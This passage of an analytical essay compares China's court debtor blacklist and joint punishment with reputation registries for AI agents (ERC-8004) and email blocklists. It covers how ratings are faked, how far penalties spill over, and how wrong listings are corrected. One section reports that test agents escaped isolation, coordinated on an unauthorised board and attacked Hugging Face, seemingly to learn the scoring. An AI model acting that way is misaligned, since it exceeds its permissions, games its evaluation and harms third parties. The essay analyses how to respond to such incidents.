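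On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged reviewers wrote nearly all the ratings. Fake ratings could also lower scores. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

At least 98.7% of the ratings on each chain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Some customers might have paid without including proof, so the researchers checked whether Base reviewers had ever made the kind of transfer used by x402, a system for payments between programs. Only 6.2% had. Customers could have paid in other ways, but this is weak evidence that most reviewers were buyers.

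The numbers were also hard to compare. On Ethereum, some people used the "review" tag for scores out of five and others for scores out of 100. On Base, all 957 ratings tagged "miner-vouch" had the value 1, which apparently meant "yes". If software averaged one of these with ordinary scores out of 100, the endorsement would lower the agent's average almost as much as a zero.

More recent counts show that the registries have grown but give little reason to think the ratings have improved. The survey *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), since updated with data to 1 September 2026, counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains and 505,567 ratings. The ratings came from only 21,872 addresses, and a single address wrote every rating on the Gnosis chain.

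By September, BNB Smart Chain had 324,450 agent registrations, more than three times its total in May. Over the same period, its ratings rose by only 182, from 29,444 to 29,626, if the two studies counted them in the same way.

A study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara reached a similar conclusion about early use of ERC-8004. It found many registrations but little activity, and the better evidence was limited to a small group of agents (*Agent-to-Agent Finance*, 2026).

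Public records could miss some genuine activity. A commenter on *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an Ethereum research forum post, suggested that agents may be working together in private and leaving few public traces. The commenter also thought that Ethereum's high fees discouraged feedback, and pointed out that Base had much more of it. Lower fees probably do encourage more ratings, but they help cheats as well as honest customers, and Base also had a much higher share of ratings from flagged reviewers.

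### How one rating can move an average

An attacker can work out exactly what rating will produce a chosen score. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, they add up to *nm*. To move the mean to a target *t*, the attacker submits a rating of

$$v = (n+1)t - nm$$

The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. To reduce its mean to zero, an attacker would need to submit

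$$v = 1{,}553 \times 0 - 1{,}552 \times 99.9 \approx -155{,}000$$

The registry would accept this number. The agent's long record offers almost no protection, because the attacker can simply choose a more extreme value.

Limiting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would stop this attack. One rating of zero would then reduce the agent's mean only from 99.90 to 99.84. The attacker would need 171 zeros to push it below 90, which would cost about 46 cents at the typical price on Base.

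Most agents have far fewer ratings and are easier to manipulate. On a scale that stops at 100, the number of perfect ratings needed to raise a mean from *m* to *t* is

$$k = \frac{n(t-m)}{100-t}$$

rounded up to a whole number. An agent with four ratings and a mean of 85, for example, needs only two perfect ratings to reach 90. Looking at tags that seemed to use a 0–100 scale, Xiong and colleagues found that a typical agent could reach 90 with just one. Between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the chain, needed no more than five.

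On Base, a fake rating cost about a quarter of a cent, and the median agent whose payments could be traced had received 70 cents. Past payments are only a rough guide to what an agent would earn with a better score, but at that price a fake rating doesn't have to bring in much to be worthwhile.

### What a median can and cannot fix

The median, the middle value when the ratings are ordered, is much harder to shift with one extreme rating. To bring the most-rated agent's median down to zero, an attacker would need at least 1,553 fake ratings, more than the number of existing ones. At Base's prices, these would still cost only about $4.

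A median is also reliable only if most ratings are honest. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote all the ratings for 86.8% of rated agents, so the median for those agents would reflect only suspect ratings.

Even when every rating is honest, a median can hide serious misconduct. Suppose the security auditor does 100 jobs and forges 20 of the reports, and customers rate it zero for the forged reports and 100 for the rest. Its mean rating is 80, but its median is 100. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest 10% of ratings before averaging, gives 87.5. Ignoring unusual ratings protects agents from false complaints, but it can also hide genuine ones.

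The registry could instead limit how much each reviewer's ratings count. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times, which resembles Gao losing points for 95 letters about one dispute. Counting only one rating per reviewer for each agent would fix this, but an attacker could switch to new addresses. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the influence of each group of addresses funded from the same source, or of each verified identity.

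They also recommend linking ratings to real payments or tasks. This would help, although an operator can pay itself through a second wallet and lose only the transaction fee. On 4 December 2025, at least 42% of the x402 payment volume that Shen and colleagues measured on Base was already the same money circulating among wallets.

A marketplace could make such reviews expensive by charging a commission. A 5% commission on a $20 audit would cost a fake customer $1 per review, about 370 times the cost of a rating on Base. A registry could also require reviewers to put down a deposit, which they would forfeit if they lost a dispute over a false rating, but this might discourage honest customers from leaving reviews.

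*AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments between agents, limits what fake identities can gain instead of detecting them. A group's limit is the capacity that honest agents have extended to it, so adding fake members does not raise the limit. If honest agents had extended $100 of capacity to an attacker's group, the limit would be $100 whether the group had one identity or a thousand. A probable drawback is that an honest newcomer who knows nobody would also get very little.

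### Leaving the scoring to others

ERC-8004's designers never meant people to rely on a raw average of ratings. One of them argued in Ethereum's discussion thread that nobody would base trust on a single rating, because people would always combine and filter ratings, perhaps by each reviewer's reputation. These calculations are hard to do on a blockchain, so the first draft kept the ratings off it. The current version stores the raw ratings on the blockchain but still leaves other services to turn them into scores.

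There is a good case for this division of work. A bank looking for a security auditor and a student looking for a proofreader need different information, and access to the raw ratings lets each use a suitable score. If one company's formula is bad, others can publish a better one without collecting the feedback again.

QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*, for example, counts only ratings whose tags are on an approved list and ignores values below 0 or above 100. These rules exclude the rating of −155,000, most of the revenue figures and the yes-or-no tags.

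But the explorer's approved list includes response time. If reviewers give this in milliseconds, as the standard allows, the explorer would ignore a value of 560 and accept one of 90 or 20. If it then averages the raw values, an agent that takes 90 milliseconds would get a better score than one that takes 20. Agents with no qualifying ratings also get a score of zero, so a buyer who sees only that number can't tell a new agent from a terrible one.

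These are mistakes in one company's formula, and the company could correct them. Missing evidence is harder to fix, because no formula can determine whether a customer hired an agent if the rating contains no sign of it. A service can discard suspicious ratings, but that would leave most rated agents on Base and BNB Smart Chain without a score.

The designers' reply is therefore more convincing about calculating scores than about recording the evidence behind them. Other services can safely calculate the scores, but the registry is the best place to record each rating's unit, its permitted range and whether the reviewer paid for the work, because the reviewer knows these things when submitting the rating. Scoring services would have to guess them later, and their guesses might differ.

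### When unlike acts can share a score

Meritown's officials and careless users of ERC-8004 both combine different things into one number. Lenders have also done this for decades, with some success. Fan Liang of Duke Kunshan University notes that credit reporting firms have built programs since the 1960s to predict whether people will default on their debts.

A credit score can combine late payments with the length of someone's borrowing history because its single purpose is to predict default. The lender can check how well each fact predicted default across thousands of past loans and weight it accordingly. If people with high scores stop repaying, the lender learns that the formula is wrong.

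Suining had no such test. Its officials asked residents which acts to include, but they could not use later events to check whether a libel should count as much as two traffic violations. "Trustworthiness" covered so much that almost any set of weights could seem reasonable. An overall ERC-8004 average has the same problem, because nobody has said what it is supposed to predict.

For the security auditor, a registry could try to predict whether an expert would find a serious vulnerability that the audit had missed. It could then test whether response time or debugging experience helped to predict this, and leave out anything that didn't. Experts would have to recheck a sample of past audits, which would be expensive, but without some check like this the weights would be guesses.

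Chishti and colleagues propose a framework called AgentReputation, in which each agent has a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work, such as debugging or security audits. Each entry records the task, the result, the date and the method of verification. Recent results and stronger forms of verification count for more. When a buyer needs an audit, the software uses only the audit card, and it can require a larger deposit or closer checking if the evidence there is limited.

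This is a much better design for choosing an auditor, but each card holds less evidence. In their example, one agent has an 85% success rate over 30 security audits. With so few jobs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, compared with about 2 points for the other agent's 500 debugging jobs. If the registry divided the audits further by programming language, each card might have only three or four results. It makes sense to split a category only when success in one part is a poor predictor of success in another.

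A smaller version of the exchange-rate problem also arises when Chishti and colleagues rank types of verification by strength, placing expert review above an automated test. The ranking does not show whether one expert review should count as much as two tests or fifty. They acknowledge that they do not yet know how to measure this, and their framework is still a concept, untested in a market.

Some conduct should be kept out of the average. If an arbitrator finds that the auditor forged a report, good ratings from 50 customers should not cancel that finding, any more than 300 hours of volunteer work should cancel abuse. The registry can show the finding next to the score, with a date and a link to the decision. A buyer who needs a web page proofread might reasonably ignore it, while a bank would probably choose another auditor.

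## Choosing penalties and limiting whom they reach

Once an arbitrator has found that the security auditor's operator ordered a forged report, somebody must still decide how to penalize the operator and whether the penalties should also affect its other agents, its staff and its customers. In China, one court decision can trigger dozens of penalties, some of which fall on people who never owed any money.

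### Two orders against one debtor

A court can make two different orders against Chen, the furniture maker who owes her timber supplier 300,000 yuan. It can put her on the blacklist, and it can impose a consumption restriction, which bars her from flights and other costly spending. Courts use consumption restrictions both to press debtors to pay and to stop them from spending money they owe, according to China Justice Observer's *7 Tips on China's High-level Consumption Restrictions* (2018).

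The consumption restriction can bind people who are not on the blacklist. The Supreme People's Court's *Einige Bestimmungen zur Beschränkung von hohen Ausgaben von Vollstreckungsschuldnern* (2019), a German translation of rules from 2015, lets a judge restrict any debtor who misses the deadline in the enforcement notice and requires the judge to restrict every debtor on the blacklist. If Chen's workshop burns down and she reports her property honestly, she can stay off the blacklist and still be barred from flying. If she then breaks the restriction, the court can blacklist her for that alone.

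| What the debtor loses | Only if blacklisted? | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flights, the fastest trains, starred hotels, golf, holidays, buying property, expensive private schools for her children | No | The court's 2015 consumption rules |
| The right to leave China | No | Civil Procedure Law |
| Privacy, since the court publishes her details | Yes | The court's blacklist rules |
| Jobs in the civil service and public institutions, and senior posts in state firms and finance | Yes | A 2016 policy document from the Party and State Council |
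| Government contracts, bond issues and founding a financial company | Yes | The same 2016 document |

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) notes that exit bans have a basis in statute, but the courts created consumption restrictions without one. The official 2025 list of penalties from the planning agency 国家发展改革委 (the National Development and Reform Commission) nevertheless cites the same article of the Civil Procedure Law for both. That article names exit bans and publicity, then adds "other measures" that the law provides for. The legal basis for consumption restrictions is weaker because it is unclear whether a court's own rules count as "the law" here.

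A judge in Hubei province raised a similar doubt in the courts' newspaper in 2016. He argued that a ban on costly spending limits personal freedom, and that only national law and the Supreme People's Court's interpretations of it may impose such limits. The courts continued undeterred, and by September 2018 they had blocked 14.63 million plane trips, according to China Daily's *Top court turns up heat on verdict compliance* (2018).

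### Joint punishment

The court needed other institutions' help to do this because it does not sell plane tickets or license banks. In January 2016, it signed an agreement with 43 other central bodies, including ministries, Party departments, the Communist Youth League and the national railway company. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court & 43 other central institutions commit to punishing judgment debtors* (2016) summarises the agreement as 32 measures.

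Most of these measures already existed, but each body now promised to use its own powers against anyone the court had listed, to instruct its local branches to do the same, and to report back every quarter. Some of the promises were firm, such as keeping debtors off flights. Under others, officials had to "consider seriously" whether an applicant was on the list, or review the application strictly. A clerk can't tell from "consider seriously" how much weight to give the listing, and refusing is probably safer for the clerk.

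Eight months later, the Party and the State Council backed the scheme in the 2016 policy document listed in the table above. They wrote that defaulters should feel "restrictions everywhere", as Beijing Review's *New Rules to Further Tie down Court Order Defaulters* (2016) reported. Many penalties for blacklisted debtors still depend on this document.

Chen's listing would travel roughly as follows:

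1. The local court enters her name and identity number in the Supreme People's Court's national database.
2. The court sends its updates to a national credit platform that the planning agency runs.
3. The platform passes the record to ministries, local governments and private credit services, which the planning agency's 2026 credit repair measures name as its recipients.
4. Banks, railways and licensing offices check the record when Chen applies for something.
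5. Customers look her up too. Yu (2022), in *What Does It Mean if My Chinese Supplier Is a Dishonest Judgment Debtor?*, advises foreign buyers to avoid signing a contract with any listed company.

Yu gives three reasons for this advice. A firm that evaded one judgment may cheat again, the penalties may leave it unable to deliver, and it may ignore a new judgment too. The second reason should concern anyone designing a registry, because a firm that cannot borrow, bid or travel will find it harder to earn the money it owes, so the penalties can hurt the creditor they were meant to help.

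In practice, the system had large gaps. The Hubei judge reported in April 2016 that the links worked for banks and transport but not yet for education, travel or business registration, and that they covered only some of the richer regions. These gaps spared some debtors, but also meant that nobody could predict what consequences a listing would have.

### What each added user costs

Every new body that uses a list makes a wrongful entry more harmful, because the innocent person loses more and another body has to correct its records. If each of 44 bodies updated its records correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, an innocent person's name would come off all 44 records only about 10% of the time.

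More users can still be worthwhile if they also prevent more harm. Suppose a marketplace's refusal to accept the security auditor costs the operator $9,000 if the operator is honest, and saves buyers $3,000 if the operator is dishonest. By the earlier formula, the marketplace should be at least 75% sure that the operator is dishonest before refusing. If nine similar marketplaces join, the harm and the benefit both grow tenfold, so the threshold stays at 75%, but each mistake now costs $90,000.

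Now suppose ten unrelated services also join, refusing to host the operator's website or handle its payroll. Each costs an honest operator another $9,000 but protects nobody from forged audits. The total harm rises to $180,000 while the benefit stays at $30,000, so the registry would need to be about 86% sure. Spillover punishments therefore require stronger evidence than penalties tied to the misconduct.

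Unrelated penalties may protect people by deterring others from misbehaving, as defenders of joint punishment would argue. Any such deterrence counts as a benefit, but it has to be large enough to justify the extra harm. The Chinese courts multiplied the penalties and then made it easier to list people, before they knew whether the deterrence was that large. In 2017, a year after the 44 bodies signed on to joint punishment, the courts dropped the ability-to-pay condition from five of the six grounds for listing.

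A registry can make the same mistake without its staff deciding anything. It may choose its standard of proof when three marketplaces check the list, and find two years later that insurers, app stores and banks check it too.

### People who owed nothing

The best-known spillover affects debtors' children. The 2015 rules forbid a restricted debtor to send a child to an expensive private school, and the 2016 agreement repeats the ban. A court enforced it in July 2018 in Hengshui, a Hebei city with some of the region's most sought-after schools. According to China Daily, the court wrote to the parents that it understood their love for their children but also wanted respect for the law.

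The court's rules required this penalty. One argument for it is that a parent who pays high fees for a child's school while owing a supplier 300,000 yuan is in effect spending the supplier's money, and the child can still go to an ordinary school. The argument is weaker when the child is already enrolled, has friends there and sits an important exam in the spring.

Neither the 2015 rules nor the 2016 agreement covered public schools and universities, and no other national rule authorised them to reject debtors' children, but some did so anyway. MERICS describes public schools that excluded the children of listed debtors as "overeager". Song, in *The West May Be Wrong About China's Social Credit System*, attributes such cases to the parents' "low credit scores", but then explains that the parents were on the debtor list for disobeying courts. The national list of penalties now allows limits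 on continuing in education only for people who evade military service or desert, so a public university that rejected a debtor's child today would be acting outside it.

Company managers are the largest group of bystanders that the rules are meant to reach. When a company defaults, the restriction also covers its legal representative, its main managers, whoever controls it and anyone directly responsible for the unpaid debt. The 2015 revision extended the ban on high-speed trains to them (China Daily, 2015). A court may also stop the legal representative from leaving the country, according to China Justice Observer.

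This makes sense for an owner who has emptied the company's accounts, but it is much harder on a hired manager. Taylor Wessing describes an executive whom the company still lists as its legal representative, and who may consider paying the company's debt personally in order to travel again. Foreign managers may be unable to check their status, since the courts' search page accepted only Chinese names and identity numbers when China Justice Observer described it. Managers who know about the restriction can ask the court for permission to spend their own money on private trips, and the court must agree if the money and purpose are as they claim.

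The rule can even reach government officials. Song counted more than 480 city and district governments on the blacklist. Their senior officials could lose access to flights and good hotels, though some may have inherited the debt from a predecessor.

Public shaming is a less precisely targeted penalty. Cao (2016) reports in *Court blacklist derails debt defaulters* that by August 2016, anyone could look up the names and identity card numbers of nearly 5 million people, and a large screen at Shanghai Railway Station showed debtors' details to passing travellers. Some local courts also had phone companies replace the ringing tone callers heard with an announcement that the person they were calling was a dishonest debtor.

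The blacklist rules allow courts to publish names in newspapers, on television, online, on noticeboards and in "other" ways. "Other" is broad enough to cover public screens and perhaps ringtones, so the law allowed these methods without requiring them. Strangers who see a name on a screen at least learn something they might want to know before lending that person money. A ringtone mostly reaches the debtor's family, doctor and employer, and the employer may end the job that would have paid the debt.

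### A national list of permitted penalties

By 2020, central officials had decided that local governments and ministries were inventing too many penalties. That December, the State Council issued guidance that required every penalty to have a basis in law, regulation or central policy, and to fit the seriousness of the misconduct. The guidance barred officials from adding penalties on the grounds that existing ones were too weak, and from forcing banks, industry associations or the media to punish people.

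The guidance called for a national list of permitted measures, and the first edition was the National Development and Reform Commission's *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2021年版）* (2021). It had 14 measures in three groups:

- Penalties that take away rights or add duties, such as bans from an industry, from senior posts, from costly spending or from leaving the country.
- Administrative measures that do not take away rights, such as closer inspection or refusal of subsidies.
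- Choices that private bodies make for themselves, such as a bank's decision to lend less.

Public bodies may impose only the penalties on the list unless a law, a regulation or a central policy document authorizes others. Local governments may add penalties that harm people's rights only if a local regulation provides for them.

The 2026 edition, issued in March, again has 14 measures. It replaced the 2025 edition and is valid for two years, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026). A November editorial in the business daily 第一财经 said the list's real purpose was to keep localities and departments from expanding penalties and one lapse from affecting a person for life, though it might look like a plan for harsher punishment.

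The 2025 edition of the list had 14 measures, but some of them contained many penalties. "Market or industry bans" counted as one measure but included pages of separate bans, for everyone from cosmetics makers to film businesses. "Listing as seriously dishonest" was another, and it covered about 40 blacklists. The edition also kept the ban on expensive private schools for debtors' children and the penalties for legal representatives.

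China's retreat therefore mostly restricted who could create penalties. Officials could no longer justify barring debtors' children from public universities, but penalties that affected people other than the debtor remained if the central authorities had approved them. This is a real improvement because debtors can now look up the penalties they may face and challenge any others. But a central policy document is enough to justify a penalty, and the Party and the State Council can issue such a document without passing a law.

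Officials have also softened their tone. In January 2024, the president of the Supreme People's Court asked judges to give more weight to debtors' circumstances and economic conditions (China Daily's *Top Court vows pressure on judgment debtors while pushing for humanized measures* (2024)). In autumn 2026, the planning agency and the central bank published a companion list of more than 200 rewards for people and firms with good records, such as faster paperwork and fewer inspections.

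An agent registry could adopt a closed list of penalties with little effort. It would publish each penalty, the conduct that leads to it and the parties it may reach, and marketplaces would agree to impose no other penalties because of a listing. The registry could not stop an outsider from copying its data and imposing harsher penalties, but it could refuse to supply updates to anyone who did.

### Whom an exclusion hits

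The "legal representative" problem takes a new form with agents, because a registry can exclude an agent, its operator, its cloud address or the model it runs on. Suppose the operator behind the forged audit runs 40 agents. The auditing agent shares its cloud address with 300 agents belonging to other people, and its model powers 20,000 agents in all.

| What the registry excludes | Who else it hits | How the operator gets around it |
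|---|---|---|
| The auditing agent | Nobody | Starts another agent in seconds |
| All the operator's agents | Customers of the other 39 | Sets up a new company |
| The network address | 300 agents with other operators | Rents another address for a few dollars |
| The model | Nearly 20,000 agents | Switches to another model |

Wider exclusions harm more bystanders and are not always harder to escape. Blocking the address harms 300 strangers and barely affects the culprit. The operator is usually the best target here too, provided the registry has verified the operator's identity.

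Whether the other 39 agents should also be penalized depends on what went wrong. If the operator ordered the forgery, buyers have reason to avoid its translation and bookkeeping agents too, because the same dishonest person controls them. If the auditing agent invented the tests because of a faulty tool that the other agents do not use, penalizing them would be a spillover with no benefit. Even a justified exclusion should let customers collect their files and have the jobs they have paid for finished. Otherwise, a shop whose accounts the bookkeeping agent has only half finished will be harmed because of a forged audit it knew nothing about.

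### What email learned about blocking addresses

Email has had this problem since the 1990s. Anyone can send a message to anyone, spammers change names freely, and no court can keep up. Volunteers and companies responded with blocklists of the network addresses that spam comes from. The best known belong to Spamhaus, which Steve Linford founded in Britain in 1998.

When a message arrives, the receiving mail server looks up the sender's address in the blocklist and, within a fraction of a second, gets a code giving the reason for any listing. One code means that Spamhaus has linked the address to spammers, another that somebody has probably hijacked the computer, and another only that the address belongs to a type of connection, such as home broadband, that should not send mail directly. The receiving server's operator decides whether to refuse the message, put it in the spam folder or count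 the listing as one of several signs of spam.

This design has two advantages over a bare list of names. A mail server can treat a hijacked computer differently from a professional spammer, and each mail provider, rather than Spamhaus, decides what to block. The second advantage is smaller when most large providers rely on the same list, because a business on it can have its email blocked almost everywhere.

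Spamhaus may list a single address or a whole range. A common range size is 256 addresses, so if six of them send spam, listing the whole range also stops mail from up to 250 others. Spamhaus has widened listings when a hosting company would not remove a spammer. In 2011, it asked A2B, a Dutch internet provider, to stop serving a hosting company called CyberBunker. A2B blocked only one address, and Spamhaus responded by listing A2B's entire address space. A2B gave in, then complained to the Dutch police that the listing was extortion.

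Both sides had reasonable arguments. A spammer with 256 addresses can move to the next one every hour, so narrow listings achieve little, and a provider that earns money from spammers may act only when its other customers complain. But those customers had done nothing wrong, and Spamhaus was using the harm to them to put pressure on the provider. The Hengshui court put pressure on parents in much the same way.

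This problem gets worse when new identities are easy to create. Under IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, one home connection often has more addresses than all of the older system, IPv4. Blocking them one at a time doesn't work, so blocklists have to cover large ranges. A registry would have the same problem if new agents cost a fraction of a cent. If it can't identify operators, it will end up excluding whole hosting companies or models, because nothing narrower works. Verifying identity reduces privacy, but it also lets a registry punish fewer people.

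### *e360 v. Spamhaus*

A listed business can sue the blocklist's operator, though the best-known suit went badly for both sides. In 2006, e360, an Illinois email marketing company, sued Spamhaus for calling it a spammer. Spamhaus first appeared in court, then withdrew its defence, arguing that an American court had no power over a British organisation. The judge ruled for e360 by default, awarded it $11.7 million and ordered Spamhaus to stop listing the company.

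A federal appeals court upheld the default in 2007 but threw out the award and the order because nobody had examined the evidence for either. The trial judge then heard the evidence and awarded $27,002. In 2011, the appeals court cut this to $3. e360's estimates of its losses had ranged from $11.7 million to $135 million, and it had failed to produce the documents needed to support them.

After five years of litigation, no court had decided on the evidence whether e360 sent spam, so the case is poor evidence either that blocklists are accurate or that they defame people. It does show that a lawsuit is a slow and uncertain remedy for a wrongful listing. Suing the list's users may be harder still in the United States. In 2008, a federal judge rejected e360's claims against the internet provider Comcast because American law protects companies that in good faith filter material they consider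 objectionable.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

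A registry would have had trouble listing anyone usefully. Listing the 700 agents would have named programs that stopped running when the test ended. Listing all 1,200 would have treated about 500 agents as guilty for using the message board. Blocking the network addresses might have helped Hugging Face during the attack, which would have justified a block only while the attack lasted.

Excluding the model would have cut off customers whose agents had attacked nobody. A brief exclusion could be justified if every copy of the model were likely to attack, but these agents were in an unusual setting, a test that asked them to hack.

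That leaves OpenAI, which was both the developer and the operator. It designed the test, ran the agents and was responsible for keeping them isolated, so it is unusually clear whom to name. But excluding OpenAI from every marketplace would punish its customers far more than its engineers, and few marketplaces would dare to do it. Exclusion works best against operators that are easy to replace, but these are rarely the operators that can do the most damage.

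California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit can target the party that controlled the safeguards without cutting off people who merely use its products. The court can demand internal records, hear OpenAI's defence and fit any remedy to what it finds. But a lawsuit is too slow to have protected Hugging Face in the week of the break-in. California filed four months later, and its allegations are still unproven.

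### Liability, throttling and spending limits

Exclusion is one of several ways to respond to a bad agent, and the alternatives do much less damage when the finding is wrong.

| Response | What it depends on | What an innocent operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | An identity that lasts | Potentially all its business |
| Liability | A named operator with money, within a court's reach | Legal costs and time |
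| Throttling | A platform that controls the agent's traffic or jobs | Some business while the limit lasts |
| Spending limit | A payment system that enforces it | Its larger jobs |

Liability makes an operator pay for the harm it caused, so the penalty grows with the damage. This suits large losses but does little to deter small ones. An operator that steals $5,000 and faces a 1% chance of paying $10,000 in damages expects to pay only $100, and one with no assets has even less to fear. A registry can help by requiring a deposit that compensates buyers when an arbitrator rules against the operator, but a deposit large enough to cover a disastrous bank audit would keep out most small firms.

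Throttling means slowing an agent down, for example by allowing it five new jobs a day instead of 500. Mail servers similarly delay messages from unknown senders. Throttling suits doubtful cases, because an honest agent can keep working while the platform watches what it does. It is a poor defence when a single job can do serious damage.

Spending limits cap what an agent can take before anyone notices. If buyers prepay at most *c* for each job, the agent may accept *r* jobs a day, and buyers need *d* days to discover a fraud, the most it can steal is

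$$G_{max} = c \times r \times d$$

With a limit of $200 a job, five jobs a day and two days to discovery, an agent could steal at most $2,000 before being caught. In the earlier example of an agent that could rebuild its reputation quickly, cheating was profitable only above $2,050, so these limits would be just low enough to make it unprofitable. A new agent has no reputation to lose and could start again for $50, so it would need a far lower limit or a deposit from its operator. The limit must also apply to all of an operator's agents combined, since ten agents with $2,000 each could steal $20,000.

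Unlike exclusion, these limits also require no proof of wrongdoing, so a marketplace can apply them to every new agent. Honest operators may find them irritating but can outgrow them. But the limits don't prevent harm that an agent can do without spending money, such as leaking medical records or attacking a website.

A proportionate response to the operator that ordered the forged audit would start with a refund to the buyer, paid from a deposit if there is one. The registry would then bar the operator from selling security audits under any agent's name. The operator's translation and bookkeeping agents could continue working with a warning beside their names, and marketplaces would hold customers' payments until the customers accepted the work. If the operator used one of those agents to sell forged work again, the registry would have good reason to exclude all of its agents.

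## Finding wrong listings and hearing appeals

Suppose the arbitrator was wrong, and the security auditor did run every test in its report. Somebody has to notice the mistake before anyone can undo the penalties. In China, victims have often discovered the mistake themselves when they tried to pay for something or buy a ticket.

### How Chinese records go wrong

The simplest error is a wrong identity number or a shared name, but well-documented examples from the court blacklist are scarce. The clearest Chinese case concerns a police record. Business Standard's *Chinese ID mix-up leaves dead man walking* reports that a 45-year-old man in Guangzhou needed a certificate of no criminal record for a job, and police told him he had been executed for kidnapping a decade earlier. He shared a name and identity number with the executed man. Lifelong identity numbers prevent such mix-ups only if each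 belongs to one person, and Irish Legal News' *And finally… Chinese whispers* reports that the authorities had dealt with more than a million duplicates since 2009.

Courts can also pursue the wrong person. 卢, 赵 and 王 (2023) describe Yan, a 72-year-old farmer in Jiangsu who needs regular dialysis. He learned at the hospital that a court had frozen the account he used for medical insurance payments. A stranger had sued him over a loan, and Yan had ignored the court papers months earlier because he knew he had never borrowed the money. The court had asked the plaintiff several times to confirm the defendant's identity, and when Yan did not respond, it ordered him to repay 257,000 yuan plus interest. Prosecutors eventually got his account unfrozen.

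Matching more details does not always prevent wrong listings. In the United States, a background check company searched court records by full name and date of birth, and still twice reported that a man had a speeding ticket that was actually his twin brother's. According to Orrick's *Eighth Circuit affirms consumer reporting agency’s reliance on court website as reasonable* (2026), an appeals court held in June 2026 that this search was a reasonable procedure, so a person can lose a lawsuit over a record even when the record is wrong.

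Identity theft is harder to detect because the documents match the victim. In August 2022, Jia, a 68-year-old scrap collector in Shanxi, could not pay for a load of cardboard with his phone because all his bank accounts were frozen, including his pension account. A court employee told him that a bank had sued him over a 200,000-yuan credit card debt and that he was on the blacklist. Jia had never applied for a credit card. In 2009, he had lent his identity card to a distant relative, Ma, who was getting a property certificate for him. Ma kept copies of both documents and used them in 2012 to get the credit card in Jia's name.

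Chinese prosecutors can ask a court to retry a civil case. Jia brought them no evidence, and his story alone did not meet their standard for accepting a case, but they investigated anyway. They traced Ma through a veterans' office, showed that the signature on the card application was not Jia's, and found that the phone number on it belonged to Ma. The court ordered a retrial in December and had cleared Jia by the following May, according to the prosecutors' newspaper, Procuratorate Daily.

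The same newspaper describes the borderline case of Yuan, who thought he had already paid his debt. He made the last payment on his home loan in October 2020. The next year, a court official phoned to say he owed money, but Yuan thought the call was a scam. He later discovered that he and his company were on the blacklist.

Yuan had in fact missed eight payments in 2016 and 2017. The bank had sued and won in his absence. He then caught up on the loan but never paid the legal costs, because he did not know about them. These and other fees came to about 7,800 yuan. Prosecutors concluded that the judgment was sound and explained it to Yuan at a hearing in May 2023, where he paid on the spot. He did owe the money, but the blacklist is meant for people who evade judgments, and Yuan had not clearly refused to pay, since he had mistaken the demand for a scam.

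It is harder to tell whether someone has obeyed a court order that did not involve money. A court told the lawyer Li Xiaolin to apologise to someone who had sued him for defamation, and he sent the court a written apology, the blog SorryWatch reports. He thought he had settled the matter, according to Human Rights Watch's *China's Chilling Social Credit Blacklist* (2017). He learned that he was on the blacklist in 2016, when a website rejected his identity card as he tried to buy a plane ticket. He flew home after buying a ticket in person with his passport, which suggests that the ban was tied to his identity card number.

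### Unable or unwilling to pay

In November 2020, a court in Zhengzhou barred a nine-year-old girl from flights, high-speed trains and hotels. Her father had received the death sentence for killing her mother and grandmother, and a man who had paid him for a flat sued the girl to get the money back. The court ordered her to repay 550,000 yuan, which she could not do. According to the South China Morning Post, the court withdrew the ban after the newspaper Southern Weekend investigated. Collection.news' *Chinese court says sorry for banning 9-year-old debt defaulter from consumption* (2020) reports that the court also apologised on social media. The blacklist rules exempt minors, but the court had used a consumption restriction instead of listing her.

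In July 2025, the Supreme People's Court published nine model cases to teach judges the difference between *shixin* (breaking trust) and *shineng* (being unable to perform). *Reflections on the Fundamental Role of Trust AND/AS Worthiness in Social Ordering* (Backer, 2025) reproduces the court's introduction. In one case, a debtor who owed damages after a traffic accident had been paying but then fell into hardship. The court treated this as inability, arranged a settlement and helped with public relief money.

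Four other cases were contract disputes involving companies. The courts gave struggling debtors a grace period of one to three months before listing them, or seized assets but let the company keep using them. For example, a technology company in Fujian facing eviction renewed its lease.

The cases encouraged judges to consider each debtor's assets and attitude individually, and focused mainly on keeping viable businesses alive. Jeremy Daum, whom Backer quotes, had expected them to show how a court should establish whether somebody can pay, but they did not. Judging debtors individually is kinder than listing them all automatically, but it gives an honest debtor little help in preparing a defence. If Chen's furniture workshop burned down, she still would not know which documents would prove that she had nothing left.

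### No reliable error rate

No reliable error rate exists for the court blacklist. 刘 (2025) reports that in 2024 the courts made 2.457 million new listings, and people returned to the market through credit repair, the procedure for clearing a bad record, in 2.821 million cases. The repair figure includes people who were correctly listed and then paid, and leaves out anyone who was wrongly listed and never removed, so it doesn't measure how many listings were mistakes.

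Known cases do not show how often listings are wrong either, because prosecutors tend to publicise errors they fixed and journalists look for striking ones, such as the case of the nine-year-old. Even a 1% error rate would mean about 24,600 wrong listings in 2024, but the published figures do not show whether the true rate was higher or lower.

### How to get a court listing corrected

Any listed person or organisation can apply for a correction on the grounds that the court should not have listed them, that the details are inaccurate, or that the entry is due for deletion. The Supreme People's Court's blacklist rules set out four steps:

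1. The debtor applies in writing to the court that is enforcing the judgment.
2. The court has 15 days to examine the application. If it agrees, it must correct the entry within three working days.
3. If the court refuses, the debtor has ten days after receiving the decision to ask the next higher court to reconsider.
4. The higher court has 15 days to decide.

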